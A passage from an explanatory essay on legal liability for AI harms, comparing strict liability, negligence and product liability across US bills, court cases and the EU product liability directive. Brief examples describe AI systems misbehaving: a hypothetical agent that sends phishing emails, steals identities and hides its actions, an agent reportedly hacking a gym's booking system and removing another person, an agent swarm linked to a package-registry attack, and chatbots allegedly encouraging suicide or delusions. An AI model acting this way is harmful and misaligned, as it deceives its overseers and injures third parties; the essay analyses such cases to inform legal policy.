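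A5607 covers anyone who "creates, distributes, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot, so a shop with a customer-service bot could be liable, whereas the institute's bill exempts such businesses. A5607 classes chatbots as products, but it does not expressly say whether victims would still have to prove a defect, as New Jersey's existing product law requires. If they did not, the bill could cover a hypothetical case that Ramakrishnan uses to show how far strict liability might extend. In it, a lawyer researching AI liability asks a model how it would respond to a depressed person, learns the heights of nearby bridges from the exchange, and kills himself. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer liable without fault.

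A5607 protects users, for whom the economic case for strict liability is usually weaker because they chose the product. Traditional doctrine, as stated in the Third Restatement, even denies strict liability claims to people who approach an abnormally dangerous activity to get a benefit from it. The best argument for New Jersey's approach is that many users, especially children, underestimate the risk of trusting a chatbot.

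Weil helped design Rhode Island's SB 358, a narrower bill that covers harm to people other than the user. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user could not have prevented this, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take.

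Under SB 358, a plaintiff would have to prove that an AI agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been. Some torts require a particular state of mind. If a court would infer that state of mind from similar conduct by a human, the court would presume that the agent had it too, unless the developer showed otherwise.

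| | Institute's model bill | New Jersey A5607 | Rhode Island SB 358 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can recover | Anyone hurt in a catastrophe | Chatbot users | People other than the user |
| Who pays | Frontier developers | Anyone who makes the chatbot available | The model's developer, if users and intermediaries are innocent |
| Harm covered | Catastrophic harm only | Any injury from use | Harm from conduct that would be a tort by a human |

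### Misuse, causation and careless victims

A developer may not be the party best placed to prevent misuse. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is then misdiagnosed, the university could have prevented the error much more easily than the developer. He compares the developer to the maker of a non-defective component that another company builds into a defective product. Courts have refused to hold such makers strictly liable, partly because the makers could not insure against every possible use.

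Supporters can reply by limiting strict liability to especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack infrastructure on its own is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, which is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple code. Deciding which of these capabilities to cover requires much the same judgement about risk as a negligence case. The institute's bill avoids the problem by basing strict liability on the size of the harm instead. But it could then make a developer pay when a criminal used an ordinary ability, such as sending emails efficiently, to do $1.1 billion of damage.

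The institute's bill might also weaken the incentives of others who could prevent harm more cheaply than the developer. Suppose a power company connects a model to its grid controls and removes the developer's safeguards. The victims would probably sue the developer, since they would not have to prove fault. The developer could not enforce a contract requiring the power company to reimburse it. The power company could still face a negligence suit, and the developer could refuse to supply careless customers. Even so, a state adopting the bill would do better to let developers recover money from careless deployers.

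Even under strict liability, victims must show that a particular developer's model caused their injury. Ramakrishnan points out that this is harder when the developer has published the weights, because the developer has no logs of what users did. Strict liability could therefore reward developers for publishing weights, which is the riskier form of release. Negligence has the same weakness, but under negligence a jury can at least count the decision to publish against the developer.

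He adds that victims might lose the leniency that courts show on causation when negligence is clear. A strict liability case may never produce evidence of carelessness, so some victims could find it harder to reach a jury. They could also sue for negligence, which the institute's bill allows, but they would then have to pay for the investigation that strict liability was supposed to spare them.

Shavell noted that strict liability can also lead victims to take fewer precautions. Suppose a company faces $60,000 of expected losses from other people's AI agents, and backups costing $10,000 would reduce those losses to $10,000. If developers paid for every loss, the company would save money by skipping the backups. If a court cut the company's damages by 40 per cent for having no backups, as the Third Restatement allows, the company would expect to bear $24,000 of losses without them, so it would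 buy the backups. The objection is weaker for bodily injury, since few people would risk their lives because they expected compensation.

Finally, strict liability makes a careful developer pay as much for each injury as a careless one, which Abungu considers unfair. He notes that most legal systems let someone accused of indirect discrimination (a practice that discriminates unintentionally) try to justify the practice before a court decides on liability. He would set clear duties for developers and require them to prove they had met those duties, as airlines must after some accidents.

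A careful developer pays less overall than a careless one because it injures fewer people. In the running example, the safeguard cuts the developer's expected damages under strict liability from $24 million to $6 million. As for fairness, if the developer does not bear the loss, it usually falls on a stranger who had no say in the release. Abungu also argues that AI could benefit society as a whole, but that is a better reason to share the loss among taxpayers than to leave it with the injured person.

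A negligence trial can also show the public which companies were careless. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that reputational damage can deter a company more than the money it loses in court. Under strict liability, victims have less reason to investigate what the company did. But he doubts that much information would be lost, because victims seeking punitive damages would still look for evidence of serious wrongdoing.

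## The case for treating AI as a product

Product liability would make a developer pay only when its system was defective, whereas full strict liability would make it pay for every injury the system caused. Under either rule, victims would not have to show which employee was careless or what the managers knew. Supporters therefore see product liability as a middle course between negligence and full strict liability.

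Courts are also familiar with product liability. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's Supreme Court let a man who was hit in the head by a piece of wood from a power tool recover from the tool's maker without proving negligence. Most other states soon adopted similar rules. A judge who would hesitate to call AI development abnormally dangerous already knows how to instruct a jury about product defects.

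Supporters also want companies to think about safety before they sell a product. Senator Marsha Blackburn argues in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that makers of planes and coffee pots must prevent foreseeable harm, and that only technology companies escape this duty. Product law usually judges a design as it was when the product left the maker, so the cheapest time to fix a fault is before release.

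### How a language model can be defective

A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design. If one bottle leaves the factory with a crack and explodes, the bottler is liable no matter how good its inspections were. Language models rarely have such defects, because every user gets the same weights. The nearest equivalent may be a server fault that garbles a correct answer about a drug dose.

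A victim could argue, more ambitiously, that a whole model departs from its intended design if it encourages suicide when the developer's published rules forbid that. If courts agreed, developers would be strictly liable for much of what goes wrong in training. But every copy of the model has the same fault, so a court would probably treat it as a design problem.

Courts use two main tests for a **design defect**. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Adam Raine's family relies on this test in its suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test suits obvious failures, since few people expect a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with a teenager. It is much less useful for deciding how often a medical model should catch a rare drug interaction. In *Soule v.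 General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience.

The other test compares the design's risks with its benefits. In many states, the victim must also identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. For a chatbot, this could be an age check, a filter that stops conversations about suicide methods, or different training data. A filter's effect is probably the easiest to prove, because an expert can add the filter and rerun the conversation. The model may answer differently each time, so the expert could report only how often the filter would have worked. Proving that different training would have prevented the harm could require training another model, which might have new faults. A competitor's model that handles the same conversation safely may be better evidence.

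A **warning defect** exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a risk that the maker knew or should have known about. Warnings are cheap, and a general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes helped OpenAI in *Walters*. But parents would not learn from that notice that a child may become dependent on a chatbot, and an on-screen warning does not protect a stranger who never sees it.

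### Why "strict" product liability is often a fault rule

In the running example, the $15 million safeguard is a reasonable alternative design because it costs less than the harm it prevents, which is also why skipping it is negligent. If the developer buys the safeguard, its product is not defective and it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore goes ahead with the $20 million release, as it would under negligence but not under full strict liability.

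The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products also limits design-defect claims to foreseeable risks. If nobody could have predicted a model's harmful behaviour, a victim may lose under this test just as she would in a negligence case.

Some differences between product liability and negligence remain. Suppose a developer hires a respected laboratory to test its model, and the laboratory overlooks the need for a practical filter. A jury might find that the developer took reasonable care but that the product was still defective. Shops and distributors can also be liable for a defect they had no way to discover.

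How far product liability departs from negligence also varies by state. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a victim shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court refused in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) to make victims prove an alternative design. In the running example, both rules raise q, the chance that a victim who sues can prove her case.

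### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling on whether AI is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, shot himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the product claims, arguing that the app was a service. At that stage, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

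Florida law had no definition of "product" that settled the question. Other courts generally agreed that ideas and words are not products, but were otherwise split. A Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by someone hit by an allegedly distracted Lyft driver, while a California court had found Facebook more like a service. Conway held that Character A.I. was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

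On the product side of that line, Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let the negligence claim proceed, reasoning that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. According to the complaint, Google had refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot that the same founders had worked on, citing its safety and fairness policies. That refusal would be useful evidence in a dispute about whether a release was reasonable.

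The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app was defective. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and her distinction between an app and its expression is hard to apply to a language model, because the model's words result from how the developer trained it. Google has already challenged the distinction in a suit over a Gemini user's suicide. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's argument that the claims are nominally about design but really about the chatbot's output.

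*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) may be the strongest precedent for Google's side. Two people relied on a mushroom guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, but the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, recounts the case. FIRE fears that if developers faced broad liability for advice, they would stop chatbots from answering useful questions about things like cleaning chemicals or a leaking roof.

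The *Winter* court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to do what it was designed to do. By that reasoning, an agent that wipes a stranger's database looks much more like a product than a chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom.

No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve product liability cases over ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review. In April, a federal judge let another suit against OpenAI go ahead, but the ruling concerned that suit's overlap with a state case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). In October, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be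 a product, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them in November, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

Plaintiffs can sometimes win even if the court doesn't treat the technology as a product. In a California trial over social media addiction, the court held that the platforms were not products, so the product claims never reached the jury (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). The jury still found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence. In June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, citing evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff whatever content she saw (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). The eight state attorneys general who sued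 OpenAI in October are using consumer protection law (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

Product status could hurt some victims. In August 2026 California's Supreme Court ruled for the drug company Gilead against patients who said it had delayed a safer HIV drug to protect its profits, but who did not allege that the older drug was defective. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* reports that the court found no duty to bring out the safer drug sooner, and expressed "significant doubts" that a maker can be negligent over a non-defective product. If chatbots are products, developers in California could argue that every negligence claim against them requires proof of a defect. A developer could also cite the case if it held back a safer model while selling an adequate one. The victim's best reply would be that the model on sale was defective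 because the safer one was a practical alternative design.

### What victims would have to prove under four American proposals

Legislators could settle the matter by declaring AI systems to be products, as New Jersey's A5607 would for chatbots. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the US Senate in September 2025. It contains four kinds of claim: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. The liability title of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, contains the same four. Two other proposals are the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states, and Vermont's *H.792* (2026).

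| Proposal | What the victim must prove about the design | What helps the victim | What helps the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act and Blackburn draft | Careless design, usually with a reasonable alternative; or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, however careful the developer was | She needs no alternative design if the design was "manifestly unreasonable" | Deployers that substantially modify a system can be liable as developers |
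| Future of Life Institute's bill | A defect under the state's existing tests | Missing safety records can count against the developer | Good testing and controls are evidence against a defect |
| Vermont H.792 | Careless design, a danger the developer knew or should have known about, and a feasible alternative | She keeps her claims under existing law | A court presumes no defect if the developer met listed safety and disclosure conditions |

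The AI LEAD Act applies the alternative-design requirement only to the claim for careless design. Its strict liability claim borrows the phrase "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" from the American Law Institute's 1965 rule but does not explain how courts should identify such a condition. Victims would choose the strict liability claim and argue that they need no alternative design. Developers would reply that Congress cannot have written a detailed requirement that every victim could avoid. The outcome of that dispute would largely determine whether the Act was a fault rule in practice.

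The Act defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in a system, so a developer could not argue that it never designed the harmful behaviour. But the definition also makes it harder for victims to call such behaviour a manufacturing defect, which they could prove without showing an alternative design.

The Act's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury and some emotional distress, which ordinary negligence law often leaves out. According to its sponsors' section-by-section summary, the Act would also cover injuries that occurred before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterward. This would help those victims but could not change past releases.

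Blackburn's draft goes further on prevention: it would bar developers of advanced systems from deploying them until they had complied with a federal evaluation programme. Developers who refused to take part could face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

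Vermont's bill uses the terms of product liability but sets a negligence standard, since the developer is liable "only if" it failed to take reasonable care. Under the bill, an alternative design can include a different way of releasing the product. A victim could argue that the developer should have offered a model as a monitored service instead of publishing its weights. She would have to show that this was practical and would not have made the model much less useful to its legitimate users.

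One clause in the Vermont bill seems to be a mistake. It requires the victim to prove that the developer "accounted for" both intended uses and foreseeable unintended ones. Read literally, the clause makes her prove that the developer did part of its job properly. The drafters presumably meant to make her prove that the developer failed to do this.

The Future of Life Institute's bill keeps each state's defect tests but lists factors for courts to consider. These include whether a person could have stopped the model in time, how well the developer protected the weights, and whether its testers had enough independence and access. Many of these factors concern the developer's conduct, so a trial over a "defect" could closely resemble a negligence trial. However, a developer could not avoid liability merely by showing that it followed the state of the art. The bill would also require developers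 to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years.

Most of these rules fit a public release better than an internal test. The AI LEAD Act's design and strict claims both refer to the time of "sale or distribution", which would be a problem for Hugging Face because the main model in its case was never on sale. Vermont's bill refers to the time the product "left the developer's control", which a lawyer might argue, with a stretch, covers an escaped agent.

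### The European directive

The European Union has already decided that software is a product. Directive 2024/2853 covers AI systems whether a company supplies a copy or runs them as a cloud service, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Because developers replace their models often, most AI systems in use should soon fall under the new rules.

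Under the directive, the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists what courts will consider for AI, including its ability to keep learning after release, its cybersecurity and the effect of updates. The directive does not generally require victims to prove an alternative design, so as written it is stricter than the law in many American states.

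The directive covers fewer victims and losses than the AI LEAD Act would. Only human beings can claim, which excludes a company like Hugging Face. They can recover for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that someone whose AI agent makes a bad payment cannot use the directive to recover the money.

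Free and open-source software is also outside the directive if nobody developed or supplied it commercially. A company that builds a model released this way into a commercial product can still be liable, so it has a reason to check the model first, but the person who published the weights does not have the same reason.

A victim who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the order must be necessary and proportionate, with safeguards for trade secrets. In an AI case, the victim would probably want conversation logs and safety test results.

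**Presumptions.** A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. When a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. For example, if a diagnostic model misses a tumour and experts cannot trace the error to any part of the model, the patient could show that the model misses such tumours far more often than comparable systems do. The developer would then have to rebut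 the presumption. This lower standard of proof matters most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true. It makes a lawsuit more valuable without changing what counts as a defect.

A developer escapes liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. In *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the same defence in the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts, provided it was accessible. An adviser to the court had said that a European manufacturer could not be expected to find a discovery published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal.

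The defence therefore doesn't protect a developer that skipped an available test, but it could excuse one whose model behaved in a way that no known test would have revealed. Weil most wants strict liability to cover accidents of this second kind. Victims will reply that everybody knows models can behave unexpectedly. Courts will have to decide whether this general knowledge defeats the defence, or whether someone must have been able to find the particular defect.

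The defence is also narrower for a model the developer can still update. The court considers what anyone could have discovered while the product was under the manufacturer's control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. A developer that hosts its model therefore has a reason to keep testing it after release.

Countries can still remove this defence, within limits. Finland and Luxembourg had excluded it under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules. Countries' preparations for the new directive have been uneven. Germany was well advanced by late October but Spain was at an early stage, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland's government had promised to meet the deadline, but Matheson found that it had not published a draft law by 4 December, five days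 beforehand. In Britain, which the directive does not bind, the Law Commission proposed in October to bring software and AI under the country's strict product liability rules.

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims that product liability does not cover. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have kept national fault rules but made fault cases easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, where the victim proved fault, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Italy has since adopted similar rules. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that provides for disclosure, a rebuttable presumption of causation and direct claims against the defendant's insurer.

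The withdrawal divided the European Parliament in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act regulates companies but does not itself give victims a right to damages. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the new law to cover the testing and development of AI as well. It would then cover accidents that happen before a developer has sold anything, such as the Hugging Face breach.

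## Whether victims can afford to sue and can prove fault

A developer pays damages only if somebody sues it. In the earlier release example, the chance that victims sue and prove causation was 0.6 under every fault standard. But victims and their lawyers consider the odds of winning before they sue, so a standard that makes fault harder to prove reduces the number of suits as well as the number of victories.

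### How a lower chance of winning stops the lawsuit

Suppose a victim suffers a $300,000 injury, and suing would cost her $150,000 in legal and expert fees. Each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States. The chances of winning below are assumptions.

| Fault standard | Chance of winning | Expected award | Expected gain after costs | Does she sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 90% | $270,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
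| Negligence | 60% | $180,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Recklessness | 30% | $90,000 | −$60,000 | No |

The victim sues only if her chance of winning is above 50 per cent. Changing the fault standard from negligence to recklessness halves that chance, so she does not sue, and the damages the developer can expect to pay fall from $180,000 to nothing. If every victim were in her position, the developer would have no financial reason to avoid these injuries, even if it knew about the danger.

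If a victim has a 90 per cent chance of proving causation, and then a two-thirds chance of proving negligence or a one-third chance of proving recklessness, her overall chance of winning is 90 per cent under strict liability, 60 per cent under negligence and 30 per cent under recklessness. If her chance of proving causation were only 60 per cent, her overall chance under negligence would be 40 per cent, so she would sue only under strict liability.

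The fall to zero depends on every victim having the same injury. At these litigation costs and chances of winning, a suit is worth bringing for an injury above about $167,000 under strict liability, $250,000 under negligence and $500,000 under recklessness. Suppose instead that four people lose $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $600,000. Three of them sue under strict liability, two under negligence and one under recklessness, so the developer's expected damages are $990,000, $540,000 and $180,000 respectively. If suing were free, they would be $1.08 million, $720,000 and $360,000. Litigation costs remove about a twelfth of the developer's expected damages under strict liability, a quarter under negligence and half under recklessness.

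Punitive damages could also change the result, because a victim who proves recklessness can often claim them. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, she would sue if she expected a total award above $500,000. But many states apply a stricter standard of proof to punitive damages, which would make her less likely to win them.

The example also assumes that she must commit the whole $150,000 at the start. Lucian Bebchuk showed in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996) that when costs come in stages, a victim can sometimes get a settlement even if the suit would cost her more than she expects to win. Suppose she and the developer each face two stages costing $75,000. After paying for the first, she would go on, because she would spend another $75,000 for an expected $90,000. The developer would therefore settle, and would pay her $90,000 if the two sides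 split the savings equally. Because both sides can foresee this, her threat to sue is credible from the beginning. If the first stage cost $100,000, she would not start, because that is more than the settlement. AI cases may well have such an expensive first stage, because much of the expense lies in getting the developer's records and having experts study them.

Most injured Americans pay their lawyers a share of any award, often a third, and nothing if the case fails. A lawyer who had to cover the whole $150,000 out of a one-third share would need to expect an award of $500,000 from a win if the chance of winning were 90 per cent, $750,000 at 60 per cent and $1.5 million at 30 per cent. On those terms, the victim in the table would struggle to find a lawyer even under strict liability.

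### What economists say about costly lawsuits

More lawsuits are not always better. In *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit in a Costly Legal System* (1982), Shavell pointed out that victims can sue too often because they ignore the costs their suits impose on defendants and the courts. They can also sue too rarely, since they don't consider how the prospect of suits affects how careful companies are.

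A victim with a $300,000 injury that no precaution could have prevented would sue under strict liability, because she expects to gain $120,000 after spending $150,000 on the case. If the developer also spends $150,000, the two sides spend $300,000 without making anybody safer, unless the expense discourages a release that was not worth making. In a second case, the developer could spend $2,000 to eliminate a 10 per cent chance of a $150,000 injury. If the injury happened, the victim would not sue, because a 90 per cent chance of recovering $150,000 is worth only $135,000, which is less than the case would cost her. If the developer could be sure she would sue, it would spend the $2,000, preventing both the injury and the lawsuit.

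Shavell's *The Fundamental Divergence between the Private and the Social Motive to Use the Legal System* (1997) extended the argument to how much the parties spend on a case and whether they settle it. P'ng's *Litigation, Liability, and Incentives for Care* (1987) modeled care, suit and settlement together, with injurers deciding how careful to be based on how they expect a dispute to end.

When suits are expensive, a negligence rule cannot keep every developer careful, a problem Keith Hylton analysed in *The Influence of Litigation Costs on Deterrence under Strict Liability and under Negligence* (1990). Victims usually cannot tell before suing whether the developer was careful. If all developers were careful, suing would be a waste of money and victims would stop. Developers would then face no liability for carelessness, and some would become careless again.

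In the figures used so far, a developer with the safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of injuring someone and one without it has a 4 per cent chance. If courts always recognise carelessness, spending $150,000 to sue over a $300,000 injury is worthwhile only if careless developers cause at least half of the injuries, which happens when at least a fifth of developers skip the safeguard. If suing cost $75,000, it would be worthwhile when about 8 per cent of developers skipped it.

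Strict liability avoids this circle because careful developers pay too. But it may bring more suits, as Shavell notes, since every victim who can prove causation has a claim. Each suit is simpler, and its predictable result makes it easier to settle. If 100 victims spend $100,000 each under strict liability, the total is $10 million. If only 50 of them think it worth suing for negligence, at $150,000 each, the total is $7.5 million. Which rule costs more to run depends on the number of suits and the cost of each, and nobody has those figures for AI.

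The cost of litigation also affects how large an award should be. *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2014) argues that the expense of a lawsuit is part of an accident's cost to society, so damages equal to the harm may be too low. In the strict liability row of the table, if the developer also spends $150,000, an injury followed by a trial costs society at least $600,000, but the developer expects to bear only $420,000. Larger awards would close the gap, but they would also make both sides spend more on litigation. The paper concludes that the best award can be above or below the harm.

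### Why fault is expensive to prove against an AI developer

The $150,000 in the example is plausible. In *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (2013), Paula Hannaford-Agor and Nicole Waters of the National Center for State Courts put the median cost of taking a case through trial at $43,000 for a car accident and $122,000 for professional malpractice, or roughly $170,000 for malpractice at today's prices. A suit against an AI developer is more like a malpractice suit than a car accident suit, because experts have to explain what the defendant should have done.

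Malpractice cases are also slow. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert et al., 2006) examined 1,452 closed claims. The average claim took five years from injury to resolution. For every dollar paid to patients, 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and courts.

Developers hold most of the evidence of fault. "Victims can't prove what they can't see," the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in support of its strict liability bill. The argument is strongest for victims who never used the system. The parents of a teenager who talked to a chatbot, by contrast, may find the whole conversation on his phone. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut, after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner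 Microsoft that December. The estate had some conversations that Soelberg had posted online, but alleged that OpenAI had refused to hand over the rest.

American courts can order a defendant to disclose its records, but usually only after the suit survives a motion to dismiss. Since *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a plaintiff in federal court has had to state enough facts to make her claim plausible. This is especially hard when she must show knowledge or recklessness, because she has to allege concrete facts about what the company's staff knew without having seen their emails. For negligence, it may be enough to describe what the system did and name a precaution that competitors take.

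Fault is sometimes visible, however. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light, without anyone examining its data. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent might be breaking into a computer system. Fault is much harder to infer from an AI system's advice about a medicine or a mental illness.

A victim has to know whose system hurt her before she can prove fault. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced the RubyGems registry, which distributes code to programmers, to suspend new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later traced the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. An ordinary business in the same position would probably not have had researchers investigate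 for free.

Causation can be just as hard to prove when the system involved is known. OpenAI responded to the Raine family's suit by saying that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Strict liability would not remove that defence, so a 90 per cent chance of winning is too optimistic for many claims about self-harm. Plaintiffs also face burdens other than expense. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, and for any videos and eulogies.

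Having several possible defendants helps a victim if one of them is insolvent, but each can blame the others, and she may need experts on all of their systems. Speakers at an October discussion, covered in Keith's *Panel* (2026), thought liability would be especially hard to establish when several parties had modified an open model, or when a user had deliberately directed an agent to do wrong. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask the court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and solvent. This would simplify the suit and still leave the victim a defendant who could pay.

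Customers may also have waived their right to sue in court. In September 2025 a mother testifying as Jane Doe told a Senate committee that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration, a private procedure without a jury. She said the company relied on terms her son had accepted at 15, which limited its liability to $100. Character.AI denied claiming that limit in her case. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) finds similar waivers among providers of AI legal advice, which often call their product "legal information" or "self-help". The paper observes that people who use such a service because they cannot afford a lawyer are badly placed to sue the provider.

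### The cases that victims have brought

Victims who do sue rarely stake everything on one fault standard.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Product defects and negligence | Partly survived a motion to dismiss, then settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Product defects, negligence, consumer law violations and, since October 2025, intentional misconduct | No verdict |
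| Adams estate v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Product defects and negligence | No verdict |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Defamation | OpenAI won without a trial |
| Eight state attorneys general v. OpenAI | Consumer law violations | No verdict |

The Raine family added the allegation of intentional misconduct after learning that OpenAI had relaxed its instructions on how ChatGPT should handle talk of suicide. The family can still win on a lower standard if the allegation fails, and it could bring punitive damages if it succeeds, so adding it does not show that intent is easy to prove. If recklessness were the minimum for any recovery, the family would have no lower standard to fall back on.

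A victim may have to argue over where she can sue before a court considers fault, as Ashley St. Clair's case shows. St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued his company xAI in New York in January 2026 because users had got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of her. She alleged that Grok was unreasonably dangerous as designed and a public nuisance. On the same day, xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. Although other people had requested the images, St. Clair had to argue about the terms because she also had an account.

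A victim who sues for breach of contract may not have to prove fault. Patients have sued health insurers over the use of AI to refuse care. In one such case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a federal judge in 2025 dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith. The patients in that case had insurance policies with the company they sued, whereas Adams had no contract with OpenAI.

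Cases so far give little guidance on how juries will treat AI developers. Axios counted a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, but no jury appears to have decided whether the developer of a general-purpose model was negligent or reckless. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to show that a developer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model, while the industry's norms are still forming.

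### The claims nobody brings

The suits also come from an unrepresentative set of injuries. Most concern deaths, where the damages may be large enough for a lawyer to risk years of work. Smaller harms are less likely to lead to a suit. Axios describes an Australian whose AI agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a full class and removed someone else from it. That person had a grievance, but any damages would probably be too small to justify a lawyer's time.

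A low number of suits could mean that models are safe or that suits are hopeless. In the example with four losses, a researcher who counted court filings under a recklessness rule would find one suit and miss the other three losses. She also can't learn much from how often plaintiffs win, because many weak cases are never filed and strong ones often settle.

Estimating how many injured people never sue requires counting injuries without relying on complaints. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) did this for medicine using New York hospital records. Reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligent treatment, of whom 8 had filed a malpractice claim. No comparable sample of AI injuries seems to exist, and building one would be harder because people who lose money to an AI agent's phishing email leave no hospital record. The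 proportion of AI victims who sue could be higher or lower than in medicine, but using the number of current lawsuits to measure the harm assumes that nearly all victims sue.

### Making it cheaper to sue, or easier to win

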